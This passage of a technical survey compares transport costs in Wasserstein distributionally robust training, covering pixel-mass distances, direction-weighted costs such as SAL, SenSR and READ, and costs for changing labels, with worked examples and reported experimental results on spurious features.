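| Feature cost, adversary edits pixels | 54.6 | 37.8 | 24.3 |
| RandAug, ordinary random transformations | 66.4 | 44.6 | 26.3 |
| AdvST | 80.1 | 64.1 | 27.1 |

AdvST also reached 94.8% on the USPS digits, where editing pixels under the feature cost had brought no clear gain. Most of the gain comes from the list of transformations. On the digit benchmark, without the extra regularisers, adding the transformations raised average accuracy from 59.3% to 77.0%. Both AdvST and the method it improves on use the feature cost, so these results show the value of restricting the adversary to plausible changes but give little evidence about which transport cost to assign to those changes.

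### Moving brightness within one image

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, use the Wasserstein distance in a different way. They treat a single image as a pile of brightness, scaled to a total of 1, and ask how cheaply it can be rearranged into another image:

d_W(x, x′) = min over plans Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The formula is the same as for W_c(P, Q), but here brightness moves between the pixels of one image, whereas in Wasserstein robust training probability moves between whole images. Wong and colleagues draw the same contrast between their work and that of Sinha and colleagues.

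This distance is small for slight shifts, rotations and distortions. Moving a whole image one pixel to the right gives a distance of at most 1, even if it turns many black pixels white. Making an image slightly greyer everywhere may give a larger distance, because brightness must travel from the light areas to the dark ones. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) finds that the distance grows roughly in line with the size of common real-world perturbations, while the Euclidean pixel distance does not.

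Wong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3% using a radius of 0.1, which is equivalent to moving a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel. A classifier trained against the attack was 76% accurate under attack and 80.7% accurate on clean images. The 76% is probably too high because, according to *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the approximation behind the attack is "substantially suboptimal" and produces images well inside the allowed radius.

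The experiments also let the adversary move brightness only within a 5 × 5 block of pixels and never between colour channels, so it cannot recolour an image or replace its background.

### Separate and shared budgets

Only two of these constructions involve a budget shared across the dataset.

| Construction | Price of a change | Set it defines |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Distance between normalised activations | Separate set for each image |
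| Wong and Kolter | Size of the latent code | Separate set for each image |
| Gowal and colleagues | 0 for z⊥, ∞ for z∥ | Separate set for each image |
| Wong and colleagues | Brightness moved × distance | Separate set for each image |
| Kumar and colleagues | Size of the transformation | W1 ball |
| Zheng and colleagues | Squared feature distance, listed transformations only | Part of a Wasserstein ball |

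Zheng and colleagues define their set by applying each transformation with the same parameters to every image, but their algorithm chooses the parameters separately for each image. The adversary therefore has more freedom in training than in the definition.

The per-image distances could also serve as transport costs, since strong duality requires little more than a non-negative cost that is zero when nothing changes. Perceptual and pixel-mass distances meet this condition. The latent distance of Wong and Kolter may not, because the typical code can produce a typical corruption instead of the original image. The modeller would then have to set the transport cost of leaving an image unchanged to zero by hand. A shared budget makes no difference for the set of Gowal and colleagues, because every allowed change has zero transport cost.

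As with pixel norms, sharing the budget across images can greatly strengthen the adversary. If a perceptual distance uses five layers with non-negative activations, two images can be at most √10, or about 3.16, apart. A separate bound of 0.5 for each image keeps every altered image close to its original, whereas a W1 budget of 0.5 lets the adversary replace about 16% of the images with any others while keeping the original labels.

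### Changes that the generator or list leaves out

An adversary that works through a generator or a list of transformations can reach only the inputs they produce. This limit can be easy to miss when the name of a transformation seems to cover the shift. In Coloured MNIST, red digits become green and green digits become red. The colour shift of Kumar and colleagues cannot make this change, because it multiplies each channel and a pure red digit has no green to multiply. The distance from a red 3 to a green 3 is therefore infinite, and the certificate does not cover the test set. Rotating the hue by a third of a circle turns red into green, so defining a colour shift as a hue rotation would let the adversary make the change.

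Generators have a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues argue that a generator trained on the source images produces styles related to those images.

Defenders can reply that a narrow set is desirable because it excludes the noise images that a large pixel ball contains. Training on a narrow set can also improve accuracy on images outside it. AdvST raised accuracy on the PACS cartoons from 25.3% to 55.3%, although none of its operations turns a photograph into a cartoon. Its small gain on DomainNet shows that such transfer is unreliable.

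Wong and Kolter add that coverage can be measured by taking a new pair of images and finding the code within the radius that best reproduces the altered image. The average error was 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions, compared with 0.029 for random codes. Accuracy on the three new corruptions is further evidence of coverage, although each belongs to the same broad category (blur, weather or digital) as some of the 12 used in training.

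The reply works best when the modeller already knows what kind of change to expect. Wong and Kolter's method needs example pairs, and the transformation-based approach needs someone to list the transformations. Neither requires a group label for every training image, as group DRO does, but both require knowing roughly what the spurious feature is. The coverage test has the same limit, because it cannot reveal that a change is missing if none of the pairs contain it.

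## The case for making some directions cheaper than others

Advocates of weighted costs, which assign a separate cost to each direction of change, argue that uniform distances are inadequate because a ball large enough to contain a realistic change in a spurious feature also contains equally large changes to the core feature. They therefore want changes to spurious features to have a low transport cost and changes to core features to have a high one.

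In the earlier example with two features, the background flips on every test point, which costs 6 per point under the Euclidean cost. A W1 ball needs a radius of 6 to contain the test distribution, but training with a radius above about 3.16 sets both coefficients to zero. With Λ = diag(1, 0.1), the same flip costs 0.6 per point. A ball of radius 0.6 contains the test distribution, and training with that radius gives a classifier that still fits the training data and relies mainly on the core feature.

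Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, call this problem over-pessimism. A learner that must guard against too large a set of distributions may give every class the same probability. Their remedy, Stable Adversarial Learning (SAL), learns the transport cost of each direction from data.

### How Stable Adversarial Learning sets the weights

SAL needs training data from several environments, meaning datasets collected under different conditions. Liu and colleagues assume that each input x consists of stable covariates S and unstable covariates V, and that in every environment

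E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S]

with the same function of S on the right. For bird photographs, S would describe the bird and V the background. Once S is known, V adds nothing to the best prediction of Y. A flexible model with plenty of data would therefore learn to ignore V even under ERM. Under this assumption, shortcuts arise only when data are scarce or the model cannot fit the relationship between S and Y, as when a straight line has to fit a curve.

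The transport cost is

c_w((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖w ⊙ (x − x′)‖₂² if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every weight is at least 1 and the smallest is exactly 1. Because the cost squares the weights, a covariate with weight 10 costs 100 times as much to change as one with weight 1. Ideally, unstable covariates would have weights near 1 and stable ones very large weights.

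Nobody has to tell the algorithm which covariates are stable. It looks for the weights that minimise

R(w) = average loss over the training environments + α · (highest environment loss − lowest environment loss)

where the losses are those of the model that robust training produces with weights w. Training alternates between the model and the weights:

1. Hold w fixed and train θ on adversarially altered examples, as Sinha and colleagues do, with c_w as the transport cost.
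2. Estimate how R responds to w. The weights affect the altered examples, these affect θ, and θ affects the loss in each environment. The algorithm multiplies the three effects together, approximating the first two from the gradient steps it has just taken.
3. Adjust w to reduce R, restore the constraint on the weights, and repeat.

The difference in loss between environments distinguishes stable covariates from unstable ones. If the correlation between V and Y differs between environments, a model that relies on V has unequal losses across them. Giving V a low weight in the transport cost lets the adversary disrupt that correlation, so the model relies on V less and the difference in loss shrinks. Minimising the average loss alone would favour high weights on every predictive covariate, stable or not, because a weaker adversary lets the model fit the training data better.

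### Simulated and tabular tests

Liu and colleagues begin with a toy regression in which Y = 5S + S² + noise and V = αY + noise. They train on 180 points with α = 1 and 20 points with α = −0.1, then test on nine values of α from −2 to 2. ERM gives V a large coefficient and makes large errors when α changes. At a radius of 20, uniform Wasserstein training has steadier errors than ERM but a much higher average error. SAL has the lowest average error and the steadiest performance. As the radius grows from 0 to 20, uniform training shrinks the coefficients of both S and V, while SAL shrinks the coefficient of V and leaves that of S almost unchanged. The penalty on ‖Λ⁻¹β‖ predicts this pattern, since a large weight on S means its coefficient adds little to the penalty.

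In the second simulation, Y depends only on S, but biased sampling makes one unstable covariate, v₀, correlate with it. If f(S) is the part of Y that S determines, a point enters the dataset with probability

|r|^(−5 · |f(S) − sign(r) · v₀|)

For r = 2, a point whose v₀ differs from f(S) by 0.2 is selected with probability 1/2, and one whose v₀ differs by 1 with probability 1/32. A negative r reverses the correlation. In the main runs, 95% of the 2,000 training points come from an environment with the value of r shown in the table and 5% from one with r = −1.1. The ten test environments range from r = −3 to r = 3. Each cell gives the mean error, with the standard deviation across test environments in brackets.

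| Value of r | ERM | Uniform Wasserstein | Invariant risk minimisation | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.484 (0.058) | 0.482 (0.044) | 0.475 (0.014) | 0.450 (0.019) |
| 1.7 | 0.561 (0.124) | 0.550 (0.114) | 0.464 (0.015) | 0.449 (0.015) |
| 2.0 | 0.572 (0.140) | 0.532 (0.112) | 0.477 (0.015) | 0.452 (0.017) |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has no transport cost. It penalises a model if rescaling its output would reduce the loss in any single environment. At r = 1.7 and r = 2.0, IRM achieves most of SAL's improvement over uniform training. IRM and SAL both use labels showing which environment each example came from, whereas ERM and uniform training pool the data. The table is therefore good evidence for using environment labels, but only the smaller gap between IRM and SAL could be due to the weighted cost.

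The third simulation is anti-causal, meaning Y influences V. Each unstable covariate is a multiple of Y plus noise, and the amount of noise varies between environments. Liu and colleagues train on environments 1 to 3 and test on environments 4 to 10, where the correlation between V and Y is weaker. The table gives prediction errors for two versions of the test.

| Method | 5 stable, 5 unstable: env. 1 | env. 4 | env. 10 | 9 stable, 1 unstable: env. 1 | env. 4 | env. 10 |
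|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.461 | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.362 | 0.580 |
| Uniform Wasserstein | 0.282 | 0.599 | 1.165 | 0.300 | 0.396 | 0.596 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.306 | 0.328 | 0.394 |
| SAL | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.458 | 0.290 | 0.287 | 0.294 |

With five unstable covariates, uniform training has an error of 1.165 in the furthest environment, compared with 0.824 for ERM and 0.458 for SAL. Liu and colleagues attribute the uniform model's high error to over-pessimism, but the errors suggest a different cause. An over-pessimistic model should do badly in every environment, yet the uniform model almost matches ERM in environment 1 and falls behind only as the correlation weakens. It seems to rely on the unstable covariates more than ERM does.

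The Euclidean penalty could produce this effect. All five unstable covariates carry the same signal, so the model can replace one coefficient of size b with five of size b/5, which cuts the norm from b to b/√5. With only one unstable covariate, that saving is unavailable, and uniform training is barely worse than ERM. If this explanation is right, a uniform cost can do worse than waste robustness on the wrong features: it can push the model towards the shortcut, as it did in the two-feature example. (The smallest radius that Liu and colleagues tried for uniform training was 1, so a smaller one might have done less damage.)

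The toy and anti-causal tests also violate SAL's assumption. Because V is generated from Y, it contains information about the noise in Y that S does not. SAL still does well, which suggests that the method can work when the assumption doesn't fully hold.

The tests on real data are smaller and show the same trade-off. In one, Liu and colleagues predict house prices in King County, Washington, from 17 features, training on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and testing on six construction periods up to 2015. SAL has the lowest average error and the least variation between periods. It beats the other methods from the third period onwards but is worse than IRM and uniform training in the first two. The validation set consists of 100 houses from the second period, so model selection uses some data from outside the training period.

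The other test uses Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Liu and colleagues divide it into ten environments by demographic attributes and train on 893 people from two of them. SAL makes fewer errors than the other methods in all eight new environments and slightly more in the first training environment.

### Smaller sets at equal radius

Liu and colleagues also prove that, for the same radius ρ, SAL's uncertainty set lies strictly inside the uniform one. SAL constrains every weight to be at least 1, so the transport cost of any change is at least as high as under uniform weights, and any distribution within ρ under the weighted cost is also within ρ under the uniform cost. Under a mild condition, some distributions in the uniform set change the heavily weighted covariates too much to remain in the weighted set. The adversary can still change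 covariates with weight 1 as much as under the uniform cost.

The result depends on setting the smallest weight to 1. In the two-feature example, Λ = diag(10, 1) follows this rule, and its ball lies inside the Euclidean ball of the same radius. Λ = diag(1, 0.1) has the same relative weights, but its ball contains the Euclidean one, because no change has a higher transport cost than in the Euclidean case and some have a lower one. The two weightings describe the same family of balls, with a radius of 10 under the first equal to a radius of 1 under the second, so whether the weighted ball is smaller than the Euclidean one at equal radius depends on how Λ is scaled.

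The theorem also holds when the weights are wrong, for example when the high weights fall on the background and so protect the shortcut. A useful set contains the shifts that will occur and few that won't. Being small is not enough, since the smallest possible set contains only the training distribution and gives ERM. The comparison also doesn't describe SAL's training, because the algorithm fixes the penalty γ instead of the radius. The case for SAL therefore depends on its experiments.

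### Free changes along sensitive directions

A modeller who knows which directions should not affect predictions can set the transport cost along them to zero. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) use this idea in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* to train models whose predictions do not depend on attributes such as gender or ethnicity. They compare their adversary to an investigator who changes the names on job applications and checks whether the applicants fare worse.

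Their method, SenSR, starts from a sensitive subspace, which contains every combination of the chosen directions. If P is the projection that removes the part of a vector lying in this subspace, the cost is

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖P(x − x′)‖₂² if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise

Movement within the subspace has zero transport cost, and all other movement has the usual squared Euclidean cost. In a linear model, the zero cost forces the corresponding coefficients to zero. A neural network has to learn the same insensitivity to movement within the subspace from altered examples. SenSR first searches for damaging changes inside the subspace, then for small changes in any direction. It also keeps a fixed budget ρ, raising γ when the average transport cost in a batch exceeds ρ and lowering γ when the average is below ρ.

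In their first experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues train a network to classify words as positive or negative from 300-dimensional word vectors. People's names should all receive the same score, but the ordinary network tends to rate names typical of white Americans as positive and names typical of African Americans as negative. To find the sensitive directions, they extract the 50 main directions in which the vectors for about 11,000 popular New York City baby names vary. Only 32 of the 94 test names are on that list. The gaps below are differences in average score between groups of names, except in the last column, which compares "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food".

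| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Euclidean cost (Sinha and colleagues) | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive subspace deleted from the inputs | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from baby names | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

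Robust training with a Euclidean cost roughly halves the race gap, and making movement in the sensitive subspace free almost eliminates it. Deleting the subspace alone reduces the gap from 7.01 to 1.00, so most of the improvement comes from knowing the directions. Robust training reduces the gap further, probably because the 50 directions do not capture every difference between names and the adversary also explores nearby changes.

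The last row shows that the sensitive directions can be too specific. Using the test names themselves gives the smallest race and gender gaps, but a cuisine gap almost five times as large as with the broader list. Yurochkin and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting.

SenSR was also tested on Adult, with a sensitive subspace containing the gender and race columns plus a direction that predicts gender from the other columns. One test compares two copies of each person that differ only in being a husband or a wife. The ordinary network gives both copies the same prediction 84.8% of the time. Deleting the subspace raises this to 86.8%, and SenSR raises it to 93.4%, although neither "husband" nor "wife" is a sensitive direction. SenSR lowers accuracy, averaged over the two income classes, from 82.9% to 78.9%, whereas deleting the subspace lowers it by only 0.2 points. No run used a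 Euclidean cost, so the Adult results do not show how much the weighting contributed.

### Expensive directions from earlier models

Instead of discounting suspect directions, the modeller can raise the price of trusted ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this with the coefficients a of an earlier linear model, such as one trained on health records from a large population. With labels fixed, the cost of changing x into x′ is

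‖x − x′‖₂² + λ(aᵀ(x − x′))²

The second term increases the transport cost when the adversary changes the earlier model's prediction. If a = (1, 0) and λ = 3, a unit change has a transport cost of 4 in the first feature and 1 in the second, and the penalty on the new coefficients is proportional to √(β₁²/4 + β₂²).

If λ is infinite, the adversary cannot change the earlier model's prediction at all. For linear regression, the worst-case squared error is then

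(√(mean squared error) + √ρ · min over κ of ‖β − κa‖₂)²

An ordinary Wasserstein ball shrinks coefficients towards zero. This one shrinks them towards the line through a, and any point on the line is free of penalty. The new model can therefore rescale the earlier one or even reverse its sign. As the radius grows, the solution approaches the best multiple of a instead of a model that predicts nothing. (With enough independent earlier models, the adversary cannot move in any direction and training reduces to ERM.)

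In simulations with few training examples, this method predicts better than uniform Wasserstein training. But the uniform method had no access to the 800 source examples used to train the earlier model. The simulations show how to use old data efficiently. They don't test robustness to a distribution shift, because the test data came from the same distribution as the target training data.

Wang, Si and Liu (2025), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend the idea to several directions a₁, …, a_m, each with its own λ. The directions form a representation, a small set of input combinations that should hold most of the predictive signal. Their method, READ, assumes that these combinations stay fairly stable between populations while everything else may shift. They choose the λ values by cross-validation, so a misleading direction can receive a λ near zero.

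READ also offers a principled way to set the radius, which is to use the smallest ball that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, contains some distribution for which the true coefficients are the best fit. When the representation is informative, this radius grows, because an adversary that cannot easily move along the representation needs a larger budget to account for the same estimation error. The confidence region for the coefficients is then narrower along the representation and wider in other directions than the standard region, so neither contains the other. When the modeller sets the radius this way, weighting therefore reduces protection along the representation and increases it in other directions.

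Wang, Si and Liu prove that READ's region is more likely than the standard one to contain the coefficients of a future population if those coefficients vary little along the representation. This still holds if the estimated representation is close enough to the true one. They acknowledge that the higher coverage can mean greater uncertainty in the other directions.

In simulated future populations, READ's mean squared error was 25.7% below that of uniform Wasserstein training and 16.0% below that of the best competing transfer method. However, the coefficients in this simulation varied equally in all directions, so the gain probably comes from better estimation and not from a match between the cost and the shift. On real data, READ predicted the levels of nine proteins on bone marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes, using 360 cells from the target batch and models trained on four other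 batches. For more than half of the proteins, it explained at least ten percentage points more of the variance than uniform training did, but uniform training again had no access to the other batches.

Both methods assume that directions that were informative in earlier data are also stable, which is false for shortcuts. In the two-feature example, an earlier model with coefficients (0.1, 0.3) would rely mainly on the background. With λ infinite, those coefficients carry no penalty and fit the new training data perfectly, so robust training keeps them or a larger multiple of them. Raising the transport cost along the earlier model's direction has therefore protected the shortcut, and the classifier gets every example wrong when the background flips.

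### Who knows which features are spurious?

An obvious objection to a weighted cost is that someone must already know which features are spurious, or have environments that reveal them. A modeller who knows that a column of a table is spurious can also just delete it.

Advocates can answer that the required knowledge is easier to obtain and less precise than the objection implies. Unlike group DRO, SenSR does not need a label for every training example. It can learn its subspace from a small subset labelled with the sensitive attribute, or from sets of examples that should be treated alike, such as the baby names. The results on names and spouses also suggest that robust training reduces reliance on related features, whereas deletion removes only the named directions.

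A uniform transport cost is no more neutral than one that varies by direction, because the units of the features already determine the relative cost of changing each one. Liu and colleagues made a choice about these relative costs when they rescaled every predictor in their house-price test.

A slightly wrong transport cost may also do limited harm. Suppose that the chosen cost and the correct one never differ by more than Δ, and that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, where distance is the square root of the cost. Apart from sampling error, Yurochkin and colleagues bound the resulting error in the worst-case loss by LΔ/√ρ. With L = 1, ρ = 0.04 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.05. But the condition on L fails in the most important case, where movement in the sensitive subspace has zero cost, because it would require every candidate network to ignore that subspace before training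 begins. The bound is therefore useful only for directions with a low but nonzero cost.

SAL comes closest to meeting the objection, since it requires only environment labels, but the environments must differ in how strongly spurious features predict the class. If 95% of waterbirds appear on water in every training environment, relying on the background creates no gap in loss between environments, so nothing in SAL's objective keeps the transport cost of changing the background low. Equal loss is also an imperfect sign of stability. A model that uses only core features will still have unequal losses if the labels are noisier in one environment than in another, and SAL would penalise it for the difference.

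Photographs pose a further problem because a pixel that shows the background in one picture may show a bird in the next, so no fixed weight on that pixel can give changes to the background a lower transport cost than changes to the bird. Most of the experiments above use table columns or word vectors, where a direction keeps roughly the same meaning across examples. The exception is a test on coloured digits, in which Liu and colleagues weight the features of a trained network. They leave learning the representation and the weights together to future work, and READ's theory covers only linear models.

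## How labels enter the cost

Most of the transport costs described so far set the label cost κ to infinity, so the adversary can change an image but not its label. A finite κ allows both. The usual cost for classification is

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ · 1{y ≠ y′}

where the last factor is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. This cost is separable, meaning that the price of changing the input is the same whether or not the label changes too. For regression, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use κ|y − y′| instead, so a large change to the label costs more than a small one.

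The adversary can flip at most a fraction ρ/κ of the labels. If a modeller suspects that 5% of the labels are wrong, a ball of radius ρ = 0.1 includes the corrected dataset only if κ is at most 2.

### The dual for logistic regression

Let mᵢ be the margin of a linear classifier on example i, and L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) the logistic loss. With the separable cost and a W1 ball, the duality theorem gives

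worst-case loss = min over γ ≥ ‖β‖∗ of [ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max{ L(mᵢ), L(−mᵢ) − γκ } ]

As with fixed labels, when γ is at least ‖β‖∗, changing the input never raises the loss by more than the transport penalty. The adversary therefore either leaves each example alone or flips its label, which incurs a penalty of γκ.

Flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m, because L(−m) = L(m) + m. The example contributes more than its ordinary loss only when m exceeds γκ, and it then contributes an extra m − γκ. A finite label cost κ therefore discourages very confident predictions.

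Suppose half the training examples have x = 3 and label +1, and the other half have x = −3 and label −1. A classifier with β = 1 has a margin of 3 on every example. The table compares two label costs at a radius of 0.1.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the recorded label | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Loss with the flipped label, minus γκ, at γ = 1 | 2.049 | −1.951 |
| Contribution of each example at γ = 1 | 2.049 | 0.049 |
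| Best γ | 3 | 1 |
| Worst-case loss at the best γ | 0.349 | 0.149 |

At κ = 1, flipping a label raises the loss by 3 per unit of transport cost, while moving an input raises it by at most 1. The adversary therefore flips 10% of the labels, which adds 0.3 to the loss. At κ = 5, flipping a label raises the loss by only 0.6 per unit, so the adversary moves inputs instead, exactly as it would if κ were infinite.

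The label cost also changes the trained classifier. If β can vary, robust training with κ = 1 gives a margin of about 2.2. This corresponds to a predicted probability of 90% for the recorded label, which is the right level of confidence when 10% of the labels are wrong. With κ = 5, the margin is about 3.4 and the probability is 97%.

In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026) extend the dual to linear classifiers with more than two classes. Each example contributes either its loss under its own label or its highest loss under any other label minus γκ, whichever is larger. They apply the method to diagnosing faults in industrial machines, where sensors are noisy and sites label the same fault differently. It beats other privacy-preserving methods in most of their tests. The gains are largest when the noise added to protect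 privacy is strong, so they support the whole method more than its label cost.

A finite κ addresses label noise, but only by limiting confidence. If a good classifier predicts the correct class for a mislabeled example, flipping the label would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label unchanged and the example keeps its full influence. The adversary gains most from flipping the labels of examples that the classifier gets right with the largest margins.

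### What an infinite label cost assumes

With κ = ∞, every distribution in the uncertainty set has the same label distribution as the training data. If 30% of the training birds are waterbirds, the set contains no distribution in which 40% are. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this assumption counterintuitive for regression, because it means that every future output must match one already recorded. They find finite values of κ more appealing.

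A second assumption, more important for images, is that every change the adversary can make preserves the true label. Training depends on this because every altered image keeps its original label. Researchers often adopt the assumption without testing it. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* allows uncertainty only in the inputs in its treatment of logistic regression, and Volpi and colleagues do the same for digits and road scenes.

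In the two-feature dataset, the background b is three times the core feature s in training. Suppose that the sign of s determines the true label and that the adversary can move every example by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, as in a W∞ ball. The adversary can then change s = +1 to s = −1, which changes the true label, but it cannot flip the background.

| Classifier (β_s, β_b) | Lowest margin when the label stays fixed | Correct about the true labels of altered examples? |
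|---|---|---|
| Core feature only, (1, 0) | −1 | Yes |
| Background only, (0, 1) | +1 | No, wrong whenever s changes sign |
| Euclidean solution, (0.1, 0.3) | +0.37 | No, wrong whenever s changes sign and b stays the same |

Robust training penalizes the core-only classifier, which is the only one that is always right. When the adversary changes s from +1 to −1, this classifier correctly changes its prediction, but training keeps the old label and counts the new prediction as an error. The background-only classifier still predicts the old label, which training counts as correct. The model therefore learns to ignore the core feature and rely on the background. The equivalent in bird photographs is a sparrow over the sea labeled "waterbird", where only the sea still supports the label.

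Making κ finite does not solve this problem. The adversary can then change the label, but it does not have to do so when the core feature changes. The uncertainty set still contains every distribution it contained with κ = ∞, including those with wrong labels.

A non-separable cost could solve the problem by forbidding any change in the sign of s unless the label changes too. The altered example would then have s = −1, b = 3 and label −1. The background-only classifier gets this example wrong and the core-only classifier gets it right, so training would favour the core feature. But the modeller must already know which feature is core to write down such a cost.

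A low cost κ for changing a label can undo the benefit of a well-chosen input cost. With Λ = diag(1, 0.1), flipping the background costs 0.6, and robust training with κ = ∞ favours the core feature. With a finite κ, the hinge loss and a radius ρ below κ, the worst-case loss at a margin of 1 is ρ times the larger of ‖Λ⁻¹β‖₂ and 2/κ. The norm ‖Λ⁻¹β‖₂ is 1 for the core-only classifier and 3.33 for the background-only classifier. If κ is 0.6 or less, 2/κ is at least 3.33, so the adversary flips labels and the two classifiers have the same worst-case loss. In this example, robust training therefore favours the core feature only if changing a label costs more than flipping the background.

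### Different prices for different pairs of classes

With a single κ, relabeling a cat as a truck has the same transport cost as relabeling it as a dog. A natural extension replaces κ with a matrix that has an entry for each pair of classes. In the dual, each alternative label then has its own penalty. This suits label noise that is concentrated in a few pairs, such as two machine faults that technicians often confuse.

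Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari (2019), in *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications*, use a class-to-class matrix for a different purpose. They want a network to resist serious confusions, such as mistaking a person for an object, even if it remains vulnerable to mild ones, such as mistaking a cat for a dog. Their matrix C measures how different two classes are. For an image of class y with predicted probabilities p_k, they measure the error as

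Σ_k C(y, k) · p_k

The Wasserstein distance between the true label and the prediction has a simple formula because the true label has all its probability on one class, so only one transport plan is possible.

Suppose C is 1 between cat and dog and 10 between cat and truck. If a network gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the error is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3. Moving another 0.1 of probability from cat to truck adds 1.0 to the error, while moving it to dog adds 0.1.

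In training, the adversary searches an ∞-norm ball around each image for the version that maximises this error minus an entropy term. The network then learns from that version with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A high entry in C therefore makes the adversary favour that pair of classes, whereas a high transport cost makes it avoid them. Using C as the transport cost between labels in a Wasserstein uncertainty set would have the opposite effect, with the adversary mostly swapping the labels of similar classes.

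Terzi and colleagues chose this design after studying where ordinary adversarial training loses accuracy. They compared the confusion matrices of standard and adversarially trained networks and found that the differences were concentrated among similar classes. The correlation between these differences and the distance between classes was −0.88 on MNIST and −0.65 on CIFAR-10, but only −0.22 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For every dataset except MNIST, they took the distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

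Raising every entry of C to a power controls the strength of the preference. The table shows results for a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10. The severity score weights each confusion under attack by the distance between the classes, relative to a reference network, so a lower score means milder errors.

| Power | Error under attack (%) | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary adversarial training) | 34.5 | −0.14 |
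| 1 | 34.6 | −0.26 |
| 2.5 | 35.0 | −0.34 |
| 10 | 39.8 | −0.53 |

A moderate power makes the errors milder with almost no loss of overall robustness, but a high power can reduce robustness sharply. On Tiny ImageNet, raising the power from 1 to 10 increased the error under attack from 70.2% to 92.6%.

This method addresses class confusion, but it uses a single number for each pair of classes, so it doesn't distinguish between the reasons for a confusion. For example, adversarial training makes networks confuse birds and aeroplanes, even though the two are far apart in WordNet. Terzi and colleagues attribute this to visual similarity, which could come from the similar shapes or from the sky behind both.

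### Label prices learned from data

Instead of taking class distances from a dictionary, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, compute them from the examples. They represent each label y by the distribution P_y of the inputs that carry it, and measure the distance between two labels by the Wasserstein distance between these distributions. In its W2 form, the cost of changing one labelled example into another is

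√( ‖x − x′‖₂² + W2(P_y, P_y′)² )

Treating each P_y as a Gaussian gives W2 a closed formula that depends only on the means and covariances. Under this distance, handwritten 4s and 9s should be closer together than 0s and 1s. The method was designed for comparing whole datasets, including those with no labels in common, not for robust training.

If this distance were used as the cost of changing a label in robust training, it could reflect which classes people are likely to mix up, but it would also reflect any spurious correlation in the data. In the two-feature dataset, one class is at (1, 3) and the other at (−1, −3), so the distance between the labels is √40, or about 6.3. The core feature alone would give a distance of 2, and the background accounts for 90% of the squared distance.

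*Bootstrap Your Uncertainty* (2025) learns the transport cost during training. It starts from entropy-regularised Wasserstein DRO, in which the adversary spreads each example over many destinations instead of sending it to the single worst one. The key step, called semantic calibration, uses inverse optimal transport. Ordinary optimal transport takes the prices as given and finds the best plan, while the inverse problem takes a plan as given and finds prices that would make it the best one. With entropy regularisation of strength ε, the best plan has the form

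π(i, j) = uᵢ · vⱼ · e^(−C(i, j)/ε)

where the factors uᵢ and vⱼ make the totals come out right. Pairs that share a lot of probability must therefore have a low price. For example, suppose that a plan matches two groups of images with two classes, and puts 0.4 on each matching pair and 0.1 on each mismatched pair. If ε is 1, matching pairs cost nothing and the two mismatches cost the same, each mismatch must cost log 4, or about 1.39.

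A second step, adaptive refinement, uses feedback from the transport problem to adjust the uncertainty set, so the costs and the set change together during training. *Bootstrap Your Uncertainty* proves that this process converges and claims state-of-the-art robustness to several kinds of distribution shift.

Semantic calibration is aimed at distribution shift in general. Inverse transport alone cannot separate core features from spurious ones, so whether the method helps with shortcuts depends on where its transport plan comes from. If a plan pairs sea photographs with "waterbird" and land photographs with "landbird" 95% of the time, as in the Waterbirds training set, the same calculation gives each mismatch a cost of log 19, or about 2.94. The learned cost would then make waterbirds on land seem a remote possibility.

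### A different reference distribution for each class

In *Robust Generalization with Adaptive Optimal Transport Priors for Decision-Focused Learning*, Sun and Liu (2026) let the label affect where the adversary can move an example, but not the cost of changing the label. They study few-shot learning, in which a model trained on plentiful data from "base" classes learns new classes from a few labelled examples.

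Entropy-regularised DRO needs a reference distribution that describes which destinations are plausible. Sun and Liu build one for each new class:

1. Measure the distance from each labelled example of the new classes to each base class.
2. Use optimal transport to match these examples with the base classes.
3. Describe each base class by a Gaussian with its mean and covariance, and mix the Gaussians in proportion to how strongly each base class matches the new class.

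For an image x and class j, the model then computes a robust score

V_j(x) = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + γε · log E[ e^(f_j(z)/(γε)) ] ]

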